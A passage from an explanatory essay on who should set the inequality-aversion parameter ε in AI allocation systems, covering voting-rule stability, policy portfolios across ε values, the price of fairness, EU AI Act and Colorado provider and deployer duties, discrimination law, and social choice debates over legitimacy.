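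In another of their examples, with 19 voters, four common rules select four different winners, and each rule picks itself when used to choose among the four. With the three judges, the median and the regret rule also each pick themselves. The median leads to plan A and the regret rule to plan B. A majority vote between the two rules favours the median, since Dana and Eli prefer plan A, while comparing them by largest regret favours the regret rule. So the test can rule out every acceptable rule or none of them. Koray and Slinko try excluding rival rules that make everybody worse off than necessary, but in their main case this leaves only dictatorship and a rule that gives one voter the worst of the efficient options.

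The median does better if preferences over ε are single-peaked. No other value can beat it in a majority vote, so a majority would never replace the median rule with one that selects a different value. Koray's result covers every possible set of preferences, including those that are not single-peaked. But this defence of the median assumes that a majority should decide between rules, which supporters of the regret rule dispute.

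Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules will last, without claiming that those rules are the best. In their model, a rule states how many votes a proposal needs to replace the status quo. A rule is self-stable if no alternative rule could win enough votes under it to replace it. Some societies have no self-stable rule. An example is a society of five voters in which three most prefer a threshold of two votes, one prefers three and one prefers four. Whatever the current threshold, enough of them would vote to replace it.

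A second threshold, for changing the rules, solves this problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that a constitution is always self-stable if it uses majority rule for ordinary matters and requires unanimity to change that rule. The much more common combination of majority rule and a two-thirds requirement for amendments can still be unstable in some societies. California set its second threshold too low. It required two-thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds but let a simple majority change that requirement, and in 2000 voters lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote.

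An organisation that sets ε by taking a median could follow their advice by making the rule for combining answers harder to change than ε. Otherwise, people who lose the vote on ε could campaign to replace the median with another average. Their theorem does not establish which rule to protect, and it applies to choices between a status quo and one alternative rather than choices along a scale.

In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich proposes a way for a group to make a decision without agreeing on a procedure. Each person names the procedure they consider right, and the group takes the decision that follows from the most people's procedures. Suppose that out of ten people, four choose the median, which selects plan A, while three choose the average of normalised scores and three choose least regret, both of which select plan B. If the group first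 voted on a procedure, the median would win and the group would adopt plan A. Dietrich's method selects plan B, because six of the ten people chose a procedure that leads to it.

Counting identical answers works better for plans than for values of ε. Dietrich defends the method only where nobody may assume in advance that some options are closer together than others, and some numbers obviously are. If three procedures gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 and two gave max-min, the method would select max-min, although the majority's answers were almost the same. People can also manipulate it by naming whichever procedure leads to their favourite plan. Dietrich suggests asking people for procedures once, before anyone knows which decisions they will apply to. A developer could do this before training any policies to choose between.

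Dietrich's method still assumes that people's own views about procedures should determine the result, and it gives each view equal weight. Manski doubts that anyone can do without such premises. Economists could ask people how they want their preferences combined, he says, but a planner would then need a second-order welfare function to combine the replies, and somebody would have to supply that function from outside. Unlike Harsanyi and Rawls, he does not expect people to converge on one way of combining preferences, though he thinks that listing the possible ways and comparing the policies that result can help a democracy decide. With the three judges, this comparison would leave plans A and B as the serious contenders. Even a direct vote between those two would be a merging rule, and plan A would win.

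## How much the choice changes what the system does

A dispute over ε matters only if different values lead a system to treat people differently. With the three plans, the third person ends up with 1, 3 or 4, depending on ε. But another system might have a policy that does nearly as well as the best one at every value, and then it would hardly matter who set ε. Kim and colleagues developed a way to check this by looking for a portfolio, a small set of policies such that, for every ε from 0 to infinity, at least one is close to the best.

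A policy is "close" to the best at a given ε if its welfare score is at least α times the highest score that any available policy could reach at that ε. Plan B, for example, scores 84% of the best average at ε = 0 and 75% of the best minimum at max-min, and does better in between. Plan B alone is therefore a portfolio for α = 0.75, but a portfolio for α = 0.9 needs all three plans.

### The search from max-min to the average

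The search starts near max-min and works down to ε = 0:

1. Find the best policy for a high ε, namely 1 + ln N / ln(1/α) for N people. At that value the score is never more than 1/α times the worst-off person's outcome, so the policy is also within α of the best at every higher ε, including max-min.
2. Lower ε for as long as this policy is guaranteed to stay within α of the best.
3. Find the best policy for the value where the guarantee runs out, and repeat until ε reaches 0.

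Step 2 can't check every value of ε, but one comparison can cover a whole interval, because a power mean never increases as p falls, and p falls as ε rises. Suppose a policy scores 90 at ε = 3, and the best policy at ε = 2 scores 100. For any ε between 2 and 3, the first policy scores at least 90 and no policy scores more than 100, so the first policy achieves at least 90% of the best possible score. If the comparison fails, the search halves the interval and tries again.

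With the three plans and α = 0.9, the search begins with plan C, which always scores 4. Plan C's score is at least 90% of the best score until ε falls to about 2.7. Plan B then meets that threshold until ε falls to about 0.3, and plan A meets it for the remaining values. The search may switch plans a little earlier, because it lowers ε only as far as it can guarantee that the current plan meets the threshold.

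The same property limits the number of policies. Each time the search moves on, except perhaps the last, the best achievable score has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α. If the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the best score can't rise by more than a factor of κ over the whole search, so the number of policies is at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α). For κ = 100, this is about 44 at α = 0.9 and about 9 at α = 0.6. These figures ignore constants, and including the factor of 2 from the proof raises them to about 88 and 19.

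The limit doesn't depend on how many people the system affects. But it requires every reward to be above zero, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a system that can leave somebody with nothing.

### Taxis, disaster relief and health calls

Kim and colleagues tried the search on three tasks. In the first, a simulated taxi chose which of four routes to serve. In the second, a simulated agency divided aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third used records from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only some of the 2,100 beneficiaries each week to encourage them to keep listening, and the policy decides whom they call.

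The table gives each portfolio's quality at the ε where it did worst, as a share of the best score.

| Task | One policy | Two | Three | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (10 policies) |
| Disaster relief | 0.706 | 0.904 | 0.937 | 1.000 (5 policies) |
| Health calls | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.000 (7 policies) |

A few policies were enough, far fewer than the theoretical limit might suggest. The guarantee failed once, when a taxi portfolio of eight policies built for α = 0.9 reached only 0.87, probably because training is partly random and doesn't always find the best policy.

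Kim and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation. It starts with one very high ε, tries 0, then keeps splitting whichever interval seems worst covered. For ten taxi policies, it solved 10 training problems instead of 144 and reached 0.92 instead of 0.99. The first policy it found for the disaster task, chosen at an ε of about 25, scored at least 88.5% of the best at every ε. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore lose at most 11.5% by accepting a policy chosen almost entirely for the worst-off. In the health task, the loss would be at most 6.2%.

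These results may understate how much ε matters, because "best" here means the best in a fixed pool. The disaster pool had 10,000 policies, built from priorities such as lowest income or greatest unmet need. The health pool had 200, each trained on a reward that a language model helped design. If no policy in a pool served the worst-off well, the best score at max-min would be low, and a policy that neglected them could still come close to that score.

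For the health task, Kim and colleagues present a portfolio of three policies built for α = 0.60. They chart each policy's total reward for every age and education bracket, relative to a baseline policy that counts all listeners equally. The three policies affect the brackets differently, so staff who choose among them also decide which ages and education levels do better.

### What a good score can hide

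A factor of 0.6 is a loose standard. At ε = 0 it allows a policy that loses 40% of the achievable total, and at max-min it allows one that gives the worst-off person 40% less than they could have had. Plan C always scores at least 63% of the best, so at α = 0.6 it would be a complete portfolio by itself, and anyone shown that portfolio would not learn that plans A and B existed. The health portfolio probably did much better than its guarantee, since the three policies in the table reached 0.982.

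A policy can score highly even if it leaves a few people much worse off. Suppose one policy gives each of 100 people 10, and another gives 95 of them 10 and the other five only 2. The second policy still scores 96% of the first at ε = 0 and 92% at ε = 1, although five people receive four-fifths less. Its score falls sharply only when ε is high.

Swapping which person gets which outcome doesn't change a plan's score at any value of ε. For example, reversing plan A's outcomes would give the first person 1 instead of 10, but the score would be the same. A portfolio needs only one of the two versions, so the search may discard the other.

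In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study a case in which outcomes for a minority can differ greatly even when the totals are almost equal. They model how many questions an AI assistant should ask before it writes an email or plans a trip. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and answering a question is as bad for a user as one wrong guess. They show that the best policy depends on the designer's aversion to inequality.

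Suppose the task has ten features, 80% of users are in the majority group, and each user departs from their group's taste on a tenth of the features. If the assistant asks nothing, it guesses the majority's taste, getting an average of 9 features right for majority users and 1 for minority users. If it asks one question, it can usually tell which group a user belongs to, and both groups score 7.38 after a deduction for the burden of answering. The overall average is 7.40 without the question and 7.38 with it, so a designer who sets ε = 0 would have the assistant ask nothing, while one who sets ε above about 0.02 would have it ask. The choice makes a large difference to the minority, but few people would defend asking nothing to raise the total by 0.3%.

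### The price of fairness

In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) prove limits, for every ε, on the share of the total that is lost compared with ε = 0, which they call the "price of fairness". They also measure how much less the worst-off person gets than under max-min. The limits below follow from their formulas and assume that everybody could gain the same amount if the system favoured them alone.

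| Setting | Most the total can fall, 4 people | Most the total can fall, 100 people | Most the worst-off can lose, 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 18% | 64% | 83% |
| ε = 1 | 25% | 81% | 56% |
| ε = 2 | 30% | 90% | 32% |
| Max-min | 36% | 96% | 0% |

These limits get worse as the number of people grows, unlike the limit for the participatory rule described earlier. With four people, ε = 2 roughly balances the two kinds of loss. Bertsimas and colleagues add that a manager with four parties to satisfy need only consider values between about 0.5 and 2, or one of the two extremes.

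The worst cases arise when some people use far more of the resource than others for the same benefit. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) tightens some of the limits. For two people at ε = 1, the total can fall by at most 6.7%, compared with 8.6% under the earlier formula. The paper also drops the assumption that everyone's potential gain is equal, and finds that the possible loss is greatest when one person could gain far more than everybody else.

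Actual losses can be much smaller. Bertsimas and colleagues used records of about 4,000 American flights by four airlines on days when bad weather forced the authorities to reassign take-off and landing slots. An outcome was the number of minutes of delay an airline saved compared with the usual first-come, first-served rule. These are the results for May 13, 2005:

| Setting | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total |
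|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 |
| ε = 0.5 | 802.5 | 862.5 | 862.5 | 1,492.5 | 4,020 |
| ε = 1 | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 |
| ε = 2 | 930 | 945 | 945 | 1,087.5 | 3,907.5 |
| Max-min | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 |

The total falls by only 8.5% from top to bottom, but airline 1 goes from 0 to 967.5 minutes. Most of that change happens between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, so the airlines had much more reason to argue about whether ε should be above 0 than about whether it should be 1 or 2.

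The loss also depended on how outcomes were defined. When Bertsimas and colleagues counted passengers' delays instead of flights' delays, max-min lost 31% of the total on the same day, because two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others. Whoever decided what to count would have affected the loss more than someone choosing between ε = 1 and max-min for flight delays.

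*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also cites measurements from medicine. Dickerson and colleagues found in 2014 that the price of fairness was small in the standard model of kidney exchange. Hasankhani and Khademi found in 2022 that, for American heart transplants, ε = 1 had a lower price of fairness than max-min.

### When the choice matters

The value of ε matters most when people benefit unequally from the same resource. Suppose Ann and Ben share 100 hours of a machine. If both get one unit of benefit per hour, every ε above 0 gives them 50 hours each. If Ann gets two units per hour and Ben still gets one, their benefits are 133 and 33 at ε = 0.5, 100 and 50 at ε = 1, 83 and 59 at ε = 2, and 67 each at max-min. The value of ε would make no difference if the machine had enough hours for both of them to do everything they wanted.

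When a system has few alternatives, a small change in ε can have a large effect, as it does where the choice switches from plan A to plan B or back, even though both plans score about 5.1 there. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy chosen for one ε stays close to the best at nearby values. For κ = 100, however, their limit on the loss is useful only for changes in ε smaller than about 0.002. It also applies to the score, which can stay almost the same while individual outcomes change sharply. The systems with the most at stake often have this problem because they allocate things that can't be divided, such as operating slots or donated lungs.

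Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, show that the type of task also matters. When people are waiting for jobs to finish, one schedule is always within a factor of four of the best possible under each of a wide range of fairness measures. Dividing identical jobs among workers of different speeds is harder. Suppose there are 100 jobs, one worker who takes an hour per job, and 99 who take two. Giving all the jobs to the fast worker takes 100 hours in total, all worked by one person. Spreading them out means nobody works more than two hours, but the total rises to 198. In tasks of this kind, any single solution can be worse than the best on some measure by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of workers. A small portfolio of solutions reduces that factor to just over four for measures that weight people by rank, though that is still a loose standard.

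### Choosing among outcomes

A portfolio lets people choose between results instead of exponents. Health workers could say, for example, whether they would accept fewer listeners overall to reach more women with little schooling. A health ministry, the beneficiaries or a citizens' assembly could choose from the same three policies.

Whoever builds the portfolio keeps considerable power. They set α, which determines how many options the people choosing see, and they select the pool of policies and the groups shown on the charts. A chart by age and education would not show that a policy neglected women in remote villages. The builder should therefore let the people choosing ask for other breakdowns, and for policies that the search discarded because they scored almost the same as those in the portfolio.

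Showing people the outcomes also makes it easier for them to choose out of self-interest, because they can find their own group on a chart. If they were choosing only a number, they may not know who would gain from it. One remedy is to have them choose in two rounds. In the first, they would see each policy's outcomes arranged from worst-off to best-off, without group names, and choose the pattern they preferred. In the second, they would see which groups were at the bottom and could reject a policy that always put the same people there.

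## Who answers for the result, and what makes the choice legitimate

Suppose a patient waits four months longer for an operation because somebody set ε at 0.5 instead of 1. The patient may want to know who must answer for the delay and what right they had to choose. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain the choice and bear its consequences. The choice is legitimate if the people entitled to make it did so in a way that those who disagree have reason to accept.

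A choice can be legitimate without anyone being answerable for it, and vice versa. Regulators and courts can reach a company that trains one value into its model, but no patient gave the company a mandate to choose that value. A citizens' assembly drawn by lot has a better claim to speak for the public, but it disbands after a few weekends and nobody can fine its members for the result. An assistant whose implied ε comes from pooled annotator comparisons does badly on both counts, because nobody gave the annotators a mandate and the developer can't explain a value it never knowingly chose.

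### Provider and deployer in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides most duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. One organization can be both, such as a hospital that builds its own scheduling system. A parent who asks an assistant to divide the household chores is neither, because they didn't develop the assistant and aren't using it for work.

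The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, and those that triage emergency patients. A system that ranks applicants for public housing would probably count, but one that divides small delays among a delivery firm's customers would not.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before release, the provider must also have the system assessed against the Act's requirements, and for most of the listed uses it does this assessment itself. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

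Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For systems embedded in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the law firm VdA gives the start date as August 2, 2028.

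None of the duties requires a particular ε. A provider could in principle meet them all at ε = 0 or at max-min, so the Act mainly settles who must explain a value, and leaves open which value is fair. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the European Union has told its AI Office to write a questionnaire for this. Including questions about which value the deployer uses and who loses by it could make the choice more visible.

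### When a new setting makes the deployer a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose.

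Suppose a developer's assessment of a hospital scheduling system covers ε from 0.5 to 2, with test results for the whole range. A hospital has been using ε = 1 and now changes it. The last column shows what would happen if the only options were the three plans from earlier.

| New ε | Likely position under the Act | Effect on the three plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Planned change; the hospital remains a deployer | Plan A replaces plan B, and the third person drops from 3 to 1 |
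| 2 | Planned change; the hospital remains a deployer | None |
| 3 | Outside the instructions; the hospital becomes the provider if the change affects compliance or purpose | None |
| 5 | As for 3, but more likely to affect compliance | Plan C replaces plan B; the third person gains 1 and the other two lose 5 between them |

The legal boundary doesn't match the consequences for patients. The change that hurts the worst-off person most is one the provider planned for, while the change from 1 to 3 could cause legal trouble without affecting anybody. This is a good reason to log changes and publish their effects even within a permitted range. The boundary also gives the provider considerable power, because a wide range in its assessment lets deployers make more changes without taking on the provider's duties.

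The Act has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes in their behaviour don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A system that adjusted its own ε in use, as *Computable Fairness* proposes, could qualify only if the provider had documented the rule for adjusting it.

When a deployer becomes the provider, it needs a new assessment, and the original provider is no longer responsible under the Act for that particular system. Under the amended text, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

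That exception could leave a serious gap. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can put such a statement in its terms. If a housing office then uses the assistant to rank applicants, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must answer for an implied ε that it did not choose and may not know how to measure. This rule doesn't oblige the company that trained the assistant to help.

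Even when the Act makes somebody responsible, the patient may not know where to complain. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the assistant built on it, the AI Office supervises that company, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise the hospital that deploys the assistant, if it is separate from the company. To choose between them, the patient would have to know whether the delay came from the trained value or from the hospital's setting.

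The Act's fines do not compensate the patient either. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and can make a company liable for a product it has substantially modified. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a tenant who merely waited longer for a repair would have no claim under it.

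### Colorado and discrimination law

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also split duties between developers and deployers. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or healthcare. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's risks. Deployers had to assess its impact, explain adverse decisions and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. Anyone who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination also counted as a developer. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected rental applicant could not sue under it.

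In August 2025, Colorado legislators postponed the start of these duties from February to June 2026 while they argued over the law's contents. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a law can split duties than of what companies in the state must do now.

Older discrimination law limits whoever sets ε. It generally forbids treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex, and in many settings it also restricts neutral rules that put one group at a disadvantage. The power mean does not depend on who gets which outcome, so changing ε does not in itself treat anyone differently because of their race or sex. Giving men and women separate weights usually would, which is another reason to let deployers set ε instead of a weight for each group.

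A neutral value of ε can still disadvantage a group. Suppose a housing association's system schedules repairs, and most of the tenants in the third person's position are disabled. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.5 would cut their benefit by two-thirds. If they challenged this under Britain's Equality Act 2010, the association would have to show that the change was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

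American courts have accepted similar claims about employment since 1971, and the Supreme Court accepted them for housing in 2015. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue where the statute allows it.

Detecting such a disadvantage requires knowing which tenants are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union has extended this permission to cover deployers and other AI systems, on the grounds that deployers can cause bias too.

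A public vote doesn't override these limits. In the kidney study described earlier, people gave older patients lower priority. If a hospital adopted that ranking and a court found it unlawful, public support would be no defence.

### Fair principles without agreement on morality

None of these laws shows that the party who must answer for a value was entitled to choose it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find principles people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Every leading theory has some implications that most people reject or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on them. On this view, a developer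 who finds Harsanyi's theorem convincing has no right to set ε = 0 for everyone, even if the theorem's premises are correct.

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning a principle that people support for different reasons. The main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because human rights promote welfare. In the three-plan example, people who favour ε = 1 and people who favour ε = 4 have an overlapping consensus on plan B.

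Consensus on ε itself is harder to find. Gabriel cites a review that found 84 AI ethics documents converging on five principles, including justice and fairness. But people who agree that AI should be fair can still disagree about whether fairness concerns only how a system makes decisions or also who gains and loses from them. A developer could therefore endorse all 84 documents and still choose almost any ε.

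Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel tentatively expects them to oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. The experiments described earlier partly support this, although most of the student groups preferred a guaranteed floor to max-min.

The third way is to vote. Gabriel thinks that a vote, unlike a good argument, shows that people have actively endorsed a principle, which helps to make it binding on them. This matters most for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale. A charity that delivers surplus food could reasonably set its own ε without a vote.

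Gabriel also wants the process to account for the possibility of widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices. This counts against training one permanent value into a system, whoever picks it, and in favour of values that people can revisit.

### Decisions that come before a vote

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first published online in 2017, objects that society has no single view for a vote to discover. Before anyone can combine people's views, somebody has to make three decisions:

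- **Standing:** whose views count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those people think.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine their answers.

Each of these is an ethical choice that can change the result. Voting alone can't settle them, because even a vote on who may vote requires an initial group of voters.

In Baum's example of self-driving cars, letting passengers choose how fast a car travels gives them standing but denies it to everyone who suffers from the extra pollution. In one study, the way the car was programmed changed its energy efficiency by up to 13%. Even one person's values can be hard to measure. An environmentalist who drives fast may believe that people should drive slowly, so a car that learned from her driving would go faster than one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire.

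The same three decisions could determine which plan a hospital adopts. Its organisers would have to decide who has standing, including whether to count the views of children (about a quarter of the world's population is under 15) or the interests of future patients. The choice of measurement matters because the British survey of life satisfaction implies plan A, while the gambles study implies plan B. The method of aggregation also matters, since the three judges' answers led to A, B or C depending on how the organiser averaged them.

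Baum concludes that consulting society can at most reduce how much designers impose their own views, and that this strengthens the case for just choosing an ethical view. He seems right about designers, but the reduction may be large. Someone who organises an assembly drawn by lot has much less influence on ε than someone who sets it directly. Developers also needn't make the early decisions. A parliament could decide who has standing, for example by using the existing electoral roll. That wouldn't end the regress of rules, but it would start from rules that most citizens already accept.

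Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow those values. For instance, a hospital chain that earned more at a low ε could pay for advertisements about long average waiting times just before a vote.

Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Marija Slavkovik make a related argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that combining people's opinions moves moral judgment elsewhere, often where it is harder to see, rather than replacing it. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, documents an important event and, they assume, is in the public domain.

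A designer could count the considerations in favour of each option, which gives 2 points for keeping the post and 1 for removing it. Or the designer could judge each option by its most important consideration alone. Both options then do badly, because keeping the post exposes the child and removing it suppresses history. If the designer asked a thousand users to vote instead, each would still have to weigh privacy against history, and the total would not show how they did it. Similarly, when people vote on ε, each person who chooses plan B has decided how much the third person's gain should count, but the total doesn't show how much.

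### The reply from social choice theory

Baum and Slavkovik explicitly disagree with *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). That paper doesn't mention Seth Baum's three problems, but it amounts to a reply, because social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views, has tools for all three. On standing, researchers have studied how to select a representative assembly or let people delegate their say to someone else. On measurement, they have studied which questions people find natural to answer and which reveal most about their preferences. On aggregation, theorems show which rules fail in which ways.

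Voting rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules each pick a different winner. But an organiser can also use the theory to choose between rules. One useful test, independence of clones, requires that adding a near-copy of an option does not change whether any other option wins.

Suppose 60% of voters prefer plan B and 40% prefer plan A. An organiser who wants plan A adds a near-copy of plan B that gives the three people 6.9, 6.1 and 3. If plan B's supporters split evenly and the plan with the most first choices wins, plan A wins with 40%. An organiser who knows voting theory would use a rule that prevents this. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the Borda count, which is implicit in much preference training, is highly vulnerable to the addition of near-copies.

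They also suggest building several AI systems when groups disagree deeply. This would work for separate organisations that can each have their own assistant, but not for hospital wards that share one operating theatre.

An organiser can use theory to show that a rule is open to manipulation, but not to decide whether future patients should count. Conitzer and colleagues leave legal and political questions to further research, and say it is still unresolved whether democratic norms such as equal votes should always apply to AI. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want its assumptions to be explicit and open to scrutiny and revision, much as the Treasury shows ministers results with and without its weights. The two positions are compatible if organisers use the theory to choose their methods, then publish and defend their decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation.

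Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions should stay with particular people, whatever the majority wants. A person might want a phone to block images that most people find acceptable, and a doctor might need to overrule a system that sorts patients. A legitimate public value of ε could therefore still allow exceptions, provided somebody answers for each one.

### The options compared

| Who sets ε | Who can be named | Who can contest the choice | Who can reverse it | Who is left out |
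|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company | Regulators and large customers; affected people mostly through the courts | The developer, usually by retraining | Almost everyone the system affects |
| Deployer | The organisation, if it logs changes | Regulators, and affected people who know a system was involved | The deployer, within what the developer allows | Patients, tenants or customers |
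| User | The employer at work; otherwise only the user | Colleagues or relatives, if they notice | The next person to change the setting | Everyone else who shares the resource |
| Public authority | A minister or agency | Courts, legislators and voters | The authority or a later government | Non-citizens, future people and small minorities |
| Affected people | The organisation that adopts their views | Participants, if there is a public record | The organisation, unless it has promised to consult again | People who are hard to reach, and future users |
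| Vote or assembly | The body that adopts the result, not the members | The public, if the organisers publish their methods | A new vote, or the body that commissioned it | Children, foreigners and outvoted groups |

For a system that allocates scarce public services, a public authority best combines accountability and legitimacy. Courts and voters can hold it to account, and it can ask an assembly or the affected people for advice before it decides. An assembly has at least as good a claim to legitimacy, but somebody else must answer for the result. Affected people come next, when the group is small enough to consult properly. Deployers and developers are easy to identify but have little claim to decide for others. The order changes for private or minor uses, where a user or deployer can reasonably choose.

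Evidence could change this ranking. No AI assembly described here has had binding power over a system. If a ministry promised to adopt an assembly's value and defend it in court, and kept that promise when the value proved expensive, the assembly would match the authority on accountability and do better on legitimacy. The authority's rank also depends on whether objections ever change its values. If an official ε proved as hard to change as Britain's elasticity of 1.0, a panel of patients with the right to reopen the question might be preferable.

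Deployers would rank higher if their logs showed that they seldom changed ε in their own favour, unlike the police forces, which did so with their threshold. From December 2027, the EU's enforcement record should also show whether regulators can identify who is responsible after somebody changes a setting. If regulators regularly fail, letting the developer fix the value would look better on accountability, though its weakness on legitimacy would remain.

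An experiment could test whether people accept a value more readily when an assembly has set it. Researchers could show participants a waiting-list decision that goes against them and tell each one, at random, that a developer, a hospital, a minister or an assembly set the value. Some participants would also see the reasons and the alternatives. People can accept a value that nobody had the right to impose, so acceptance doesn't prove that a choice was legitimate. But if participants objected just as much to the assembly's value as to a developer's published one, the cost of an assembly would be harder to justify.
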